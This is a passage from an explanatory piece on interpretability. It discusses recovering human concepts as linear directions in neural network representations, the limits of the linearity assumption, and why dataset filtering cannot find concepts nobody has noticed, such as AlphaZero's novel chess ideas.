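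If we know who selected each photograph, we can separate the groups and treat their rules as two atoms. As with size and redness, four suitable datasets would be enough to recover both. We can then use the groups' disagreement to learn about two concepts that share a word. For a contested concept such as fairness, however, there may be nearly as many rules as annotators, and it may be hard to decide which of the recovered atoms should be called fairness.

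Assuming that a concept is linear is less restrictive than it seems, because we can often choose latent coordinates that make it linear. It is harder to make several concepts linear at once. For example, people easily use the concepts of a dot's horizontal position x, its vertical position y, and its distance from the centre of a picture. If x and y are the latent coordinates, the distance √(x² + y²) is not a weighted sum of them. Polar coordinates would make distance linear, but not x or y.

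Rajendran and colleagues defend the linearity assumption by citing many studies in which networks represent human concepts as directions. These studies support the assumption well for concepts such as sentiment, but they mostly looked for directions, so they provide less evidence about concepts that take some other form. Leemann and colleagues also assume linearity, and say perfect scores are usually out of reach because of nonlinear encoding. Zheng and colleagues don't assume linearity, but they need suitably varied classes.

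Filtering can't find concepts that nobody has thought of. Adding one more atom typically takes only one more dataset, but someone has to notice the distinction before selecting examples of it. No grandmaster could have picked out examples of AlphaZero's new chess concepts in advance, for instance. Methods that start from a network's structure or behaviour can find such concepts, but people then have to work out what they are.
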